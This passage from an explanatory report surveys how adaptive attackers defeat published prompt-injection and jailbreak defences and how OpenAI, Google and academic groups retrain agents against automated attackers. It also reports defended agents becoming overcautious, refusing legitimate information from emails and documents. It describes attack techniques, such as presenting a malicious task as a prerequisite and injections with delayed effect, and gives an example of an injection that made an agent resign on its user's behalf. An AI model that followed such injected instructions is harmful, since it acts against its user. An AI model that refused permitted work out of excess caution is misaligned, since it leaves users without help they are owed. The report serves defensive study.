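Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They tested it from 24 positions that already contained rings, playing 30 games from each. The original attacker won 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network of similar depth. However, the attacker was not retrained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also held up against the original attacker.

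*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing agent does badly. It doesn't require training an opponent, so if such methods worked on Go programs, they could remove much of the computation that limited the nine rounds.

KataGo has also adopted larger and stronger networks, most recently in April 2026. But greater strength at ordinary Go is not good evidence of resistance. During training, Tseng and colleagues' transformer program became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original ring attacker.

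### What carries over to language agents

The Go attackers had some advantages that people attacking a commercial agent may lack. They could play unlimited games against a private copy of KataGo and run its network on any position they chose, but they could not see or directly use its weights. KataGo stayed the same throughout each attack, and the attackers could lose any number of games without being banned. A company that hosts an agent can look for repeated attempts, close accounts and update its safeguards while an attack is under way. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs might also benefit from a defence that keeps learning while an attacker is still training.

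But an attacker needs this kind of access only to discover a weakness. Pelrine beat a stranger's bot with a method he learned from games against a private copy. Someone could likewise develop an injection on a freely downloadable model and try it on a commercial agent, though it might not transfer well. The ring attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two Go programs it had never trained against.

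In other ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than Marta's assistant. A player has a limited number of legal moves, and KataGo never has to decide whether its opponent is honest. The assistant has to act on some emails and refuse others, and its developer may give it a new tool next month. Tseng and colleagues conclude that resistance will probably be even harder to achieve in such open-ended settings.

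That conclusion may be too pessimistic. A human novice can learn to defend against ring attacks from a short explanation, but KataGo cannot learn from explanations. A developer can explain a trick to a language model, which might then recognise versions it has never seen. However, Ye and colleagues found evidence that current defences rely on an attack's resemblance to familiar ones, which is a reason to doubt that this happens reliably today.

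Language models showed a pattern similar to KataGo's when researchers trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), this training reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 45.0% to 7.2%, but another still succeeded 25.3% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, argues that its attack software can run again after a developer retrains a filter, so "the attacker always moves last". The attacker also moved last in the Go experiments, though outside an experiment the developer can respond again.

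## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Retraining KataGo stopped the old attacks but not new ones. Nasr and colleagues found much the same with language models when they retested 12 published defences. Attackers who could adjust to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Northeastern University. Their paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in 2026.

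The researchers tested ten of the defences against prompt injection. The other two are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get harmful content out of the model.

### How the attacks adapt

All the attacks repeated the same four steps. The attacker proposes several pieces of text, scores how close each came to working against the defended system, selects the most promising and updates its approach before proposing more. A test with static attacks stops after the second step.

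Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four forms. One uses gradients, which are calculated from the model's weights and show which changes to a text would make the harmful output more likely. Gradients work well on images, because software can adjust a pixel slightly, but in a text it has to swap whole words. The researchers found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used them against only one defence. They had more success with reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by adjusting its weights to favour those that scored well.

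The search attack needed no training. Its software kept a pool of earlier attempts, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write improved versions of some of them, and could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. A separate model scored every attempt from 1 to 10 to show which failures had come close. Finally, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, then revise the text and try again.

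The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because attack software sometimes learned to raise its score without causing the intended harm.

### Results for each kind of defence

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles work such as email, chat and travel bookings. The researchers ran the search attack on 80 of its scenarios. The attack success rate is the share of those scenarios in which the search found at least one working injection.

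Prompting defences change the text around the material an agent reads. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios against these defences, but the search succeeded in more than 95% against each. A common trick was to present the malicious task as something the agent had to finish before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does nothing to counter that. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an optimised instruction to prevent jailbreaks, and attacks using reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time.

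Three other defences, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised that to 96%. Reinforcement learning defeated StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case the researchers tried.

The researchers also tested four filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search beat three of them in at least 90% of scenarios, often with injections that read like routine office notes. It beat the fourth, PIGuard, in only 71%, but PIGuard also removed a lot of harmless text that the agent needed. The agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

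The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while it reads the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. The researchers got past it every time. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs take the same action, the untrusted text probably caused it. The attack software succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of how MELON worked. When the researchers gave it a full description, it wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

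### People did better than software

On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contestants did better partly because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search had one run at it. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

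The contest also shows how a low success rate per attempt can turn into certain failure for the defender over many attempts. In one scenario, contestants attacked an agent that ran on GPT-5 Mini and was defended by prompt sandwiching, and only 0.2% of their submissions worked. If every submission had the same independent chance, attackers would need 347 of them for an even chance of at least one success, which a contest this size can easily supply. The defence had no visible effect, since 0.2% of submissions also worked without it.

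### Why static tests mislead

Developers often design defences with well-known attacks in mind, or even train on them, so a good score on a static test may show little more than that a defence stops those attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are "often among the easiest to break" with new attacks.

A defence may also score well because the model already resists the test attack without it. AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. *AutoDojo* reports a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The static attack succeeded against the undefended model only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence would have looked nearly perfect.

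Researchers in image recognition had learned this years earlier. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against such changes and found that seven mainly hid the gradients that attack software follows, leaving the weakness in place. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still got past all 13 defences it examined. Many developers had reused an attack tailored to a different defence. Carlini and Tramèr later worked on the 2025 study with Nasr.

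### Collecting attacks in advance or during training

One of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues studied withstood their attacks. At each step of training, its developers generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier and trained it on those, rather than on attacks collected beforehand. The finished classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, while accuracy fell to zero for several of the other defences. It was much less resistant to kinds of image changes it had not been trained on.

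Nasr and colleagues consider this difference crucial. They write that only training of this kind has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the range of attacks it covered. In their view, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed in the same way as image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks. On that reading, the three failures are weak evidence against training an agent and an automated attacker together, as some companies do.

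Generating attacks during training does not guarantee resistance either. KataGo went through nine rounds of retraining against updated attackers, a similar method, and a new attacker still won most of its games against it. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack used in training must be strong. If it often fails to find the model's weaknesses, the model will not learn to resist an attacker who does find them.

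An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defences on agents built from two small models. Its adaptive attacks beat each defence in more than half of 100 test cases. One defence retrained the model on examples of attacks, which cut the success rate of ordinary injections against one agent from 56% to 12%. This was an especially weak form of training, because the examples included only attacks that the agent had already resisted. The attackers had full access to the weights of the models and defences, which someone attacking a commercial agent would not have.

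### Whether the attackers had unrealistic advantages

Nasr and colleagues' results show that these particular defences failed. They are weaker evidence that defenders who adapt must also fail, because the study covered only one round. The attackers studied each finished defence, but no developer then retrained against the new attacks and tried again. Tramèr and colleagues similarly said of their own results that they were not claiming the techniques they had defeated were worthless.

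The study also excluded some of the defences most likely to hold. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan. They say such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

The large attack budget mattered less than it might seem. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. However, the attackers had unusually good information, including filters' confidence scores, which an outsider attacking a real product would rarely see.

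*AutoDojo* tests defences against a much more limited attacker. After each batch of attempts, its attack software receives only the number that succeeded, and it has six rounds to improve. It has no information about which defence the agent uses, or whether the agent uses one at all. The table shows the share of 389 test cases in which the attacker succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

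| Filter | Static attack | *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

These rates are far below those in Nasr and colleagues' study, and the filters provided some protection. Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard stopped nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The attack also succeeded less often against newer models. With PIGuard in place, it worked 4.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% against DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

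Extra rounds of improvement helped this attacker only modestly. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, its success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after 12. Telling the attack software why its attempts had failed and showing it PIGuard's scores lowered the success rate from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the software focused on getting past the filter and its injections became less persuasive to the agent. An attacker who repeats one method may therefore stop improving fairly soon, but the contest suggests that other attackers could still succeed where that method had stalled.

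The share of attacks that PIGuard let through also depended on how much the user left to the agent. It was 17.3% when the user had specified exactly what to do, but 54.2% (from only 24 cases) when the user had asked the agent to follow all the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list, where an injection can look like one more item. *AutoDojo* also covers four defences that restrict what an agent may do, and these generally held up better than the filters.

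### Whether combining defences helps

Developers rarely rely on one defence, and Zhan and colleagues say their study is limited because it didn't test combinations. Nasr and colleagues meant to test each defence separately, though they also report getting past several filters used together. In some of their other tests, they added defences to a version of Llama 3.3 that already had MetaSecAlign's training, so those tests also covered combinations. The table gives the search attack's success rate for each pairing, with the median number of tries before the first success in brackets.

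| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 with MetaSecAlign | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 100% (14) | 96% (37) | 75% (58) |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 99% (14) | 99% (37) | 47% (73.5) |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% (14) | 100% (17) | 99% (37) | 69% (38) |
| Protect AI | 90% (30) | 94% (22) | 94% (61) | 81% (81) |
| PromptGuard | 94% (21) | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) | 75% (45) |
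| Model Armor | 90% (22) | 82% (22) | 82% (70) | 56% (76) |
| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 61% (45) | 64% (93) | 49% (82) |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 95% (13) | 84% (77) | 71% (110) |

Adding MetaSecAlign's training to each of the four filters barely changed the attackers' final success rate, and with PIGuard the rate was slightly higher. If the two defences failed independently, using both should have stopped more attacks than using either alone. *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2017 study of image classifiers, similarly found that combinations of weak defences were not much stronger than their individual parts.

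The combinations did slow attackers down. With a filter in place, MetaSecAlign's training roughly doubled or tripled the median number of tries before the first success. The delay could help a defender who can catch attackers. If each try has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, someone who needs 45 tries to get past PIGuard has a 36% chance of being exposed by then, and someone who needs 93 has a 61% chance.

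The choice of model often mattered more than the added defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defence except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues did not investigate why. They believe the search would also succeed often against GPT-5 Mini if it had a larger budget, but they did not test this.

### A defence designed after the failures

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the response that the 2025 study left out. Its method, RETA, rewards attack software for finding new techniques, as PIPETTE does. The RETA and PIPETTE teams come from the same three universities.

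They first tried training a small model on successful attacks generated by reinforcement learning. After this training, one family of attacks that the model had not seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Most of the generated attacks had copied two templates. For RETA, the researchers collected a more varied set of attacks. They also trained the model to check, before each action, whether the action followed from the user's request, which stays the same however an injection is worded.

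He and colleagues then tried six adaptive attacks against RETA on two small models. The most successful attack worked in three of 40 scenarios on one model and two of 40 on the other. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway.

This is a real improvement, and it complicates the distinction Nasr et al. draw. He et al. collected their attacks against an undefended model before training the defended one, so the defence learned from a fixed set. The variety of those attacks seems to have made up for at least some of the limitations of training on a fixed set.

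But He and colleagues' attacks may have been weaker. They succeeded against MetaSecAlign an average of only 12.5% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The two studies used models of different sizes, so the comparison is rough. Even so, RETA's low rates do not show that it would withstand Nasr and colleagues' search.

*RAISED* (2026), which describes another defence and was published a year after Nasr and colleagues' study, claims resistance only to static attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that failed because the attack software never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, since a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Nasr and colleagues had seen such a failure reversed when their attacker, which did badly against Data Sentinel at first,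 found a few partial successes and rapidly refined them into an attack that worked.

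## Companies that train agents against automated attackers

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated were no longer being updated when the attacks began. A company that runs its own agent can keep retraining it, and can use attack software to find what still fools it. OpenAI and Google have both described how they do this, and in 2026 several research groups published related experiments on smaller models.

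### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

In the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI described a security update it had made to this agent after finding a new class of prompt injections with its own attack software.

OpenAI first uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a language model that writes injections. It chose this method partly because the harms it wants to test for, such as an unwanted bank transfer, can take an agent many steps. The attacker often gets no feedback on whether an injection worked until the end, and reinforcement learning can handle that delay.

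The attacker can also test a draft before committing to it by sending it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and can repeat this several times. According to OpenAI, the finished attacks can steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated tools could only get an agent to output a particular phrase or take a single wrong action. This attacker wrote the email that made the agent resign on its user's behalf.

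OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It wants the agent to ignore the injected instructions and carry on with the user's task. OpenAI had already released one version trained this way to all Atlas users when it published its account.

OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and its safety instructions. TechInformed reports that in OpenAI's demonstration, the updated defences flagged the resignation email. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

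OpenAI argues that it can search for attacks better than outsiders can. Its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to users. The company also knows how its defences work, has direct access to its models and can use a lot of computation. The attacker is built from a frontier model, so it should improve as OpenAI's models do.

Inside information doesn't always help an attacker much. It helped Nasr and colleagues' attack software get past MELON, but *AutoDojo*'s attack software did slightly worse when it had access to a filter's scores. OpenAI also has to find weaknesses before many outsiders do. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, a browser company that had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to indirect injection.

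OpenAI's account doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, so it shows that the process found some attacks and led to changes, but not how much harder the agent became to fool.

### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI published figures in 2026 for newer models, but not for the Atlas agent of the previous December. By July it had a stronger attacker, GPT-Red. An early version of GPT-Red found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's latest model also scored above 97% on several of the company's tests of indirect prompt injection in web browsing and developer tools.

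OpenAI's models did worse on harder tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The rate for Sol is about 75 times the 0.05% that OpenAI reported for direct attacks, which arrive through the chat itself. If each attempt independently has a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

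OpenAI trained and tested these models with the same family of attack software, which is a reason for caution. KataGo also did well against the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to a new one.

GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker outside its training, though. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those GPT-Red had trained on, and had human red-teamers attack the same scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. People had done better than software in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but that software had no special training.

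### Google's retraining of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) gives fuller figures from Google DeepMind, which attacked Gemini 2.0, used the results to train Gemini 2.5 and then attacked the new model.

In each test, an earlier part of the conversation contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contains the injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send this information to the attacker. Since a real attacker would not know what a user had said earlier, a single injection has to work across many conversations. The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the best injection works.

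Shi and colleagues searched for injections in three main ways:

- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to propose injections and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely Gemini was to obey.
- **Beam Search** starts with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to obey.
- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries several variations at once and drops the least promising. It sees only what Gemini writes, not the probabilities behind it.

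Gemini 2.0 had little resistance without added defences. For every kind of private information and every tool in the study, at least one method found an injection that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Producing a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers first had a model rewrite successful injections to fit new situations, which gave them many thousands of examples. To get good replies for Gemini to imitate, they added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept only the replies that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. Gemini learned from these replies and from further reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through the email tool but left out the calendar tool, so that the researchers could test whether Gemini would also resist attacks there.

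They then ran the searches again with the new model as the target. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

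The average of the six rates fell substantially, from 89% to 42%. The improvement looked much larger in a static test, where the researchers reused injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0 and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that without the adaptive attacks, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

TAP's result on the calendar tool is the most worrying, because TAP has the least information about the model and its success rate barely fell. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may partly explain this, since a model better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. The two models differ in many ways besides the training against injections, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

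The retraining did not clearly increase the number of queries attackers needed either. TAP found its best injection after 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5 with each tool, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Actor-Critic needed about three times as many queries for Gemini 2.5 as for Gemini 2.0 with the email tool, but fewer with the calendar tool. These counts are hard to compare because the best injections against Gemini 2.5 worked less often.

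In one test, warning the model not to reveal private information protected it more than the training did. Shi and colleagues placed the warning after the untrusted text. With it, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, a blanket warning would interfere when a user wants an agent to share private information, for example to give a passport number to an airline. The researchers tested only the model, whereas Google's products add other protections.

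### Many attacks but few tricks

Google wanted varied training examples because it expected a model trained on a narrow set to fail against unfamiliar attacks. Zorz's news report, which draws on *PIPETTE* (2026) by He, Wang and colleagues, describes an experiment on this problem in which agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack. The same four researchers had written the June paper on RETA, the defence that trains a model to check each action against the user's request.

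For the November paper, the researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. They trained models on the attacks each tool found, and later on attacks from their own tool. They also compared two training methods. In one, the model imitates examples of good behaviour, and in the other it acts for itself and earns a reward if it finishes the user's task without obeying the injection.

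The table shows the highest success rate among three unfamiliar attacks on 40 test tasks. It also shows how many of 97 ordinary tasks each model could still complete with no attack present.

| Source of attacks | Training | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Qwen3-4B: ordinary tasks | Llama-8B: attack success | Llama-8B: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 61.9% | – | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 15.0% | 49.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
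| PISmith | Imitation | 12.5% | 53.6% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 2.5% | 58.8% | 5.0% | 29.9% |
| RL-Hammer | Reward | 27.5% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| PISmith | Reward | 47.5% | 60.8% | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| PIPETTE | Reward | 20.0% | 59.8% | 10.0% | 35.1% |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, and its attacks led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But only one of those differences is large (27.5% against 47.5%), and the others are one or two tasks out of 40. For Llama-8B, the two collections were also almost the same size, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer. The main finding therefore rests mostly on one model trained in one way.

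The results for PIPETTE's own attack tool are stronger evidence that variety matters. Its attacks led to the lowest success rate in all four comparisons, even though its collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B. Having more attacks evidently does no harm if they are different enough.

To measure variety, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack. Software then reduced thousands of descriptions to a small set of basic tricks, and a language model scored from 0 to 1 how fully those tricks explained unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's tricks levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE bases its reward for new techniques on the same kind of score.

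Counting differences in wording works less well. RL-Hammer's developers also tried rewarding it for variety, but found that it earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and his colleagues caution that they have not compared the language model's judgements with human ones, and that a lack of variety may not be the only cause of the weaker defences. Their collections of attacks also differed in size and sampling method.

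An experiment in the RETA paper gives weaker support. In it, He and colleagues divided the search for attacks into five phases and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each. When the search had no reward for variety, an unfamiliar attack succeeded 20% of the time against the model from the first phase and 25% against the model from the last. With the reward, the success rate fell from 50% to 20%. That trend is encouraging, but the last model trained with the reward was no more resistant than the first model trained without it.

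### Taking turns

PIPETTE and RETA collect attacks on an unprotected model and then train the defended model once. As the PIPETTE paper acknowledges, this cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after training. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) instead alternated between attacks and training for ten rounds.

Their attacker chooses where to place the injection, what kind of trick to use and how to word it. It explores these choices as a tree and returns more often to branches that have worked. It also gives priority to attacks that take effect only after the agent has made several more moves that look reasonable. After each round, the agent trains on the attacks that succeeded.

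Yang and colleagues added the preference for late attacks after a small experiment. They rewrote 48 standard attacks so that each blended into the agent's work and took effect several steps later, without changing the attacker's goal. The success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a monitoring defence called TSGuard.

They then compared what happened when both sides learned and when only one did:

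| Who learns | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and agent | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Agent only, against a static set of attacks | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |
| Attacker only, with no preference for late attacks | 27% | 51.0% |

The agent that trained on static attacks looks best here only because it faced the same attacks each time. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against an agent trained on static attacks and 4.2% of the time against one trained with an attacker that learns.

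The third row is the closest to what happens between a company's releases, when the public version stays the same and attackers can keep improving. If outsiders can search as well as Yang and colleagues' software, the time between releases matters a good deal, so OpenAI's emphasis on a fast response makes sense.

The finished agent also did fairly well against attacks that adapt to it. *AutoDojo* attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against MetaSecAlign, and attacks in another adaptive test succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 17.5%. But the main results do not include a long new search against the finished agent, which is the test KataGo failed after its nine rounds.

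The rankings also depend on who does the testing. On Llama 3.1 8B and tasks from AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that static attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against RETA and 2.7% against MetaSecAlign. Yang and colleagues tested both defences on the same model with a different selection of AgentDojo attacks, and found rates of 10.2% for RETA and 2.5% for MetaSecAlign. Published scores from a defence's own developers are therefore a poor guide to which method is best.

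### Forgetting old attacks

Another risk of repeated training is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses some of what it learned before when it learns something new. An attacker could exploit this by reusing a trick that the developer had trained the agent to resist a year earlier.

Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) measured this directly in *COPA*. They took 15 kinds of injection from a public benchmark, trained Llama 3.1 8B on nine of them, one after another, and kept the other six for testing. At each stage, the model practised on the new kind and on some stored examples of the old ones. It practised most on the old attacks it was closest to falling for, which the researchers identified by comparing how likely it was to give a safe reply and an unsafe one.

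Their measure of forgetting is called backward transfer. Let T be the number of kinds in the sequence, and let m(i, j) be the share of attacks of kind j that the model resists after it has learned the first i kinds. Then:

Backward transfer = the average of m(T, j) − m(j, j), for j from 1 to T − 1

Suppose the model resists 95% of attacks of the third kind just after learning about them, but only 80% at the end. The third kind then contributes −0.15 to the average. A negative average means the model has lost more resistance to old attacks than it has gained.

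| Version | Attack success rate | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 3.5% | +0.028 |
| COPA, with old attacks chosen at random | 16.3% | +0.003 |
| COPA, with learning from fixed pairs of replies | 33.5% | −0.231 |

Choosing old attacks at random caused no forgetting on average, but it left the model much easier to fool. Careful selection therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the training more effective. Forgetting was severe only in the last version, which learned from pairs of good and bad replies prepared in advance. The standard version writes several replies at each step and learns from a judge's judgments of them, so its training responds to its current mistakes.

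COPA did not prevent forgetting completely. When the researchers repeated the experiment on models from two other families, backward transfer fell as low as −0.052. The test was also much simpler than an agent's work. The model wrote replies but did not use tools, and the nine kinds of attack came in a planned order, from simpler to more complex. A real attacker could switch between old and new attacks at any time.

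OpenAI has not said how it guards against forgetting in Atlas. Its training concentrates on attacks that currently succeed, so it would include an attack Atlas had forgotten how to resist only if the attack software tried it again. Google says it runs its attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, which should reveal forgetting, at least for the methods in its collection.

### Agents that become less useful

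An agent can avoid every injection by refusing to act on anything it reads, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent has become overly cautious. After Llama-8B learned by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%, so some of its resistance may have come from doing very little.

Rewarding the agent for finishing tasks helps, but a single reward at the end gives it little information. An agent that obeys the injection and an agent that ignores it but gives up too soon both get no reward, although they need different corrections. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token the agent writes. The developers know where the injection is during training, so they can compare how likely the agent would be to write the token if told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under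 the first instruction score higher.

With this addition, the two models completed 64.9% and 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training. PIPETTE's training also reduced the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack against a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 70.0% to 5.0%, but the share of tests in which the model completed the user's task under that attack fell from 97.5% to 90.0%.

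CoDeL rewards the agent separately for resisting the injection and for making progress on the user's task. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%. The attack success rate also rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, so at least in this case, rewarding progress on the task made the agent safer as well.

Tests on Llama show why a defense should be judged both by how many attacks it lets through and by how many tasks the agent completes safely under attack. TSGuard let through 3.4% of attacks and CoDeL 5.1%, but under attack the agent safely completed none of its tasks with TSGuard and 79.7% with CoDeL.

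RETA had more trouble with usefulness. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. He et al. found that the model sometimes refused to use any information from an outside source, even when the user's task depended on it. If Marta asked such an assistant to pay the amount on an invoice, it might treat the amount as an attack.

Google reports no noticeable loss of ability from Gemini's training, and cites the model's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This is reassuring about Gemini's general quality, but less so about whether the agent now ignores legitimate requests in emails and documents, a problem RETA had.

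### Whether the internal attacker resembles real ones

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that internal attacks help a defender most when they exploit the weaknesses that outsiders would find. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker for Atlas discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The software may be finding strategies that human attackers would find later, or ones they would not look for.

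The comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers doesn't settle this. Their success rates add up to less than 100%, so the humans could have succeeded only in scenarios where GPT-Red failed. That is unlikely, but it would help to know how many of the successful human attacks GPT-Red missed.

In Google's results, the training worked best against Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens, and worst against TAP, which writes ordinary sentences. This is concerning because TAP's attacks resemble the social engineering that OpenAI sees in real attacks much more than Beam Search's do.

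In OpenAI's own indirect tests, its model Luna was slightly harder to fool than its model Terra. But when Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub, Luna was the only model that obeyed any. The replay was small and covered only one kind of work, so this result may not hold more widely. Still, it suggests that doing well against a company's own attacks does not guarantee resistance to the attacks that strangers write.

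A company whose internal attacker searches only against its latest model may also miss attacks that outsiders developed on other models, including older ones. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences for Gemini 2.0 with each of their three search methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections developed against the undefended model worked better on the defended model than injections developed against it directly. They suspect that some defences confuse the search without removing the weakness.

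The academic studies tested against even narrower attackers. PIPETTE's adaptive tests used a small model with four billion parameters to write the attacks. RETA's tests covered only single sessions, whereas a real injection could stay in a shared document and affect an agent for weeks. Yang and colleagues argue that attacks with a delayed effect are more realistic than the usual kind, but they did not check how often real attackers use them.

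OpenAI can reduce this problem by adding techniques from real attacks to its training. But OpenAI must first notice the attacks, and Terra rarely reported the ones in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

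## Successive Claude models measured by number of attempts

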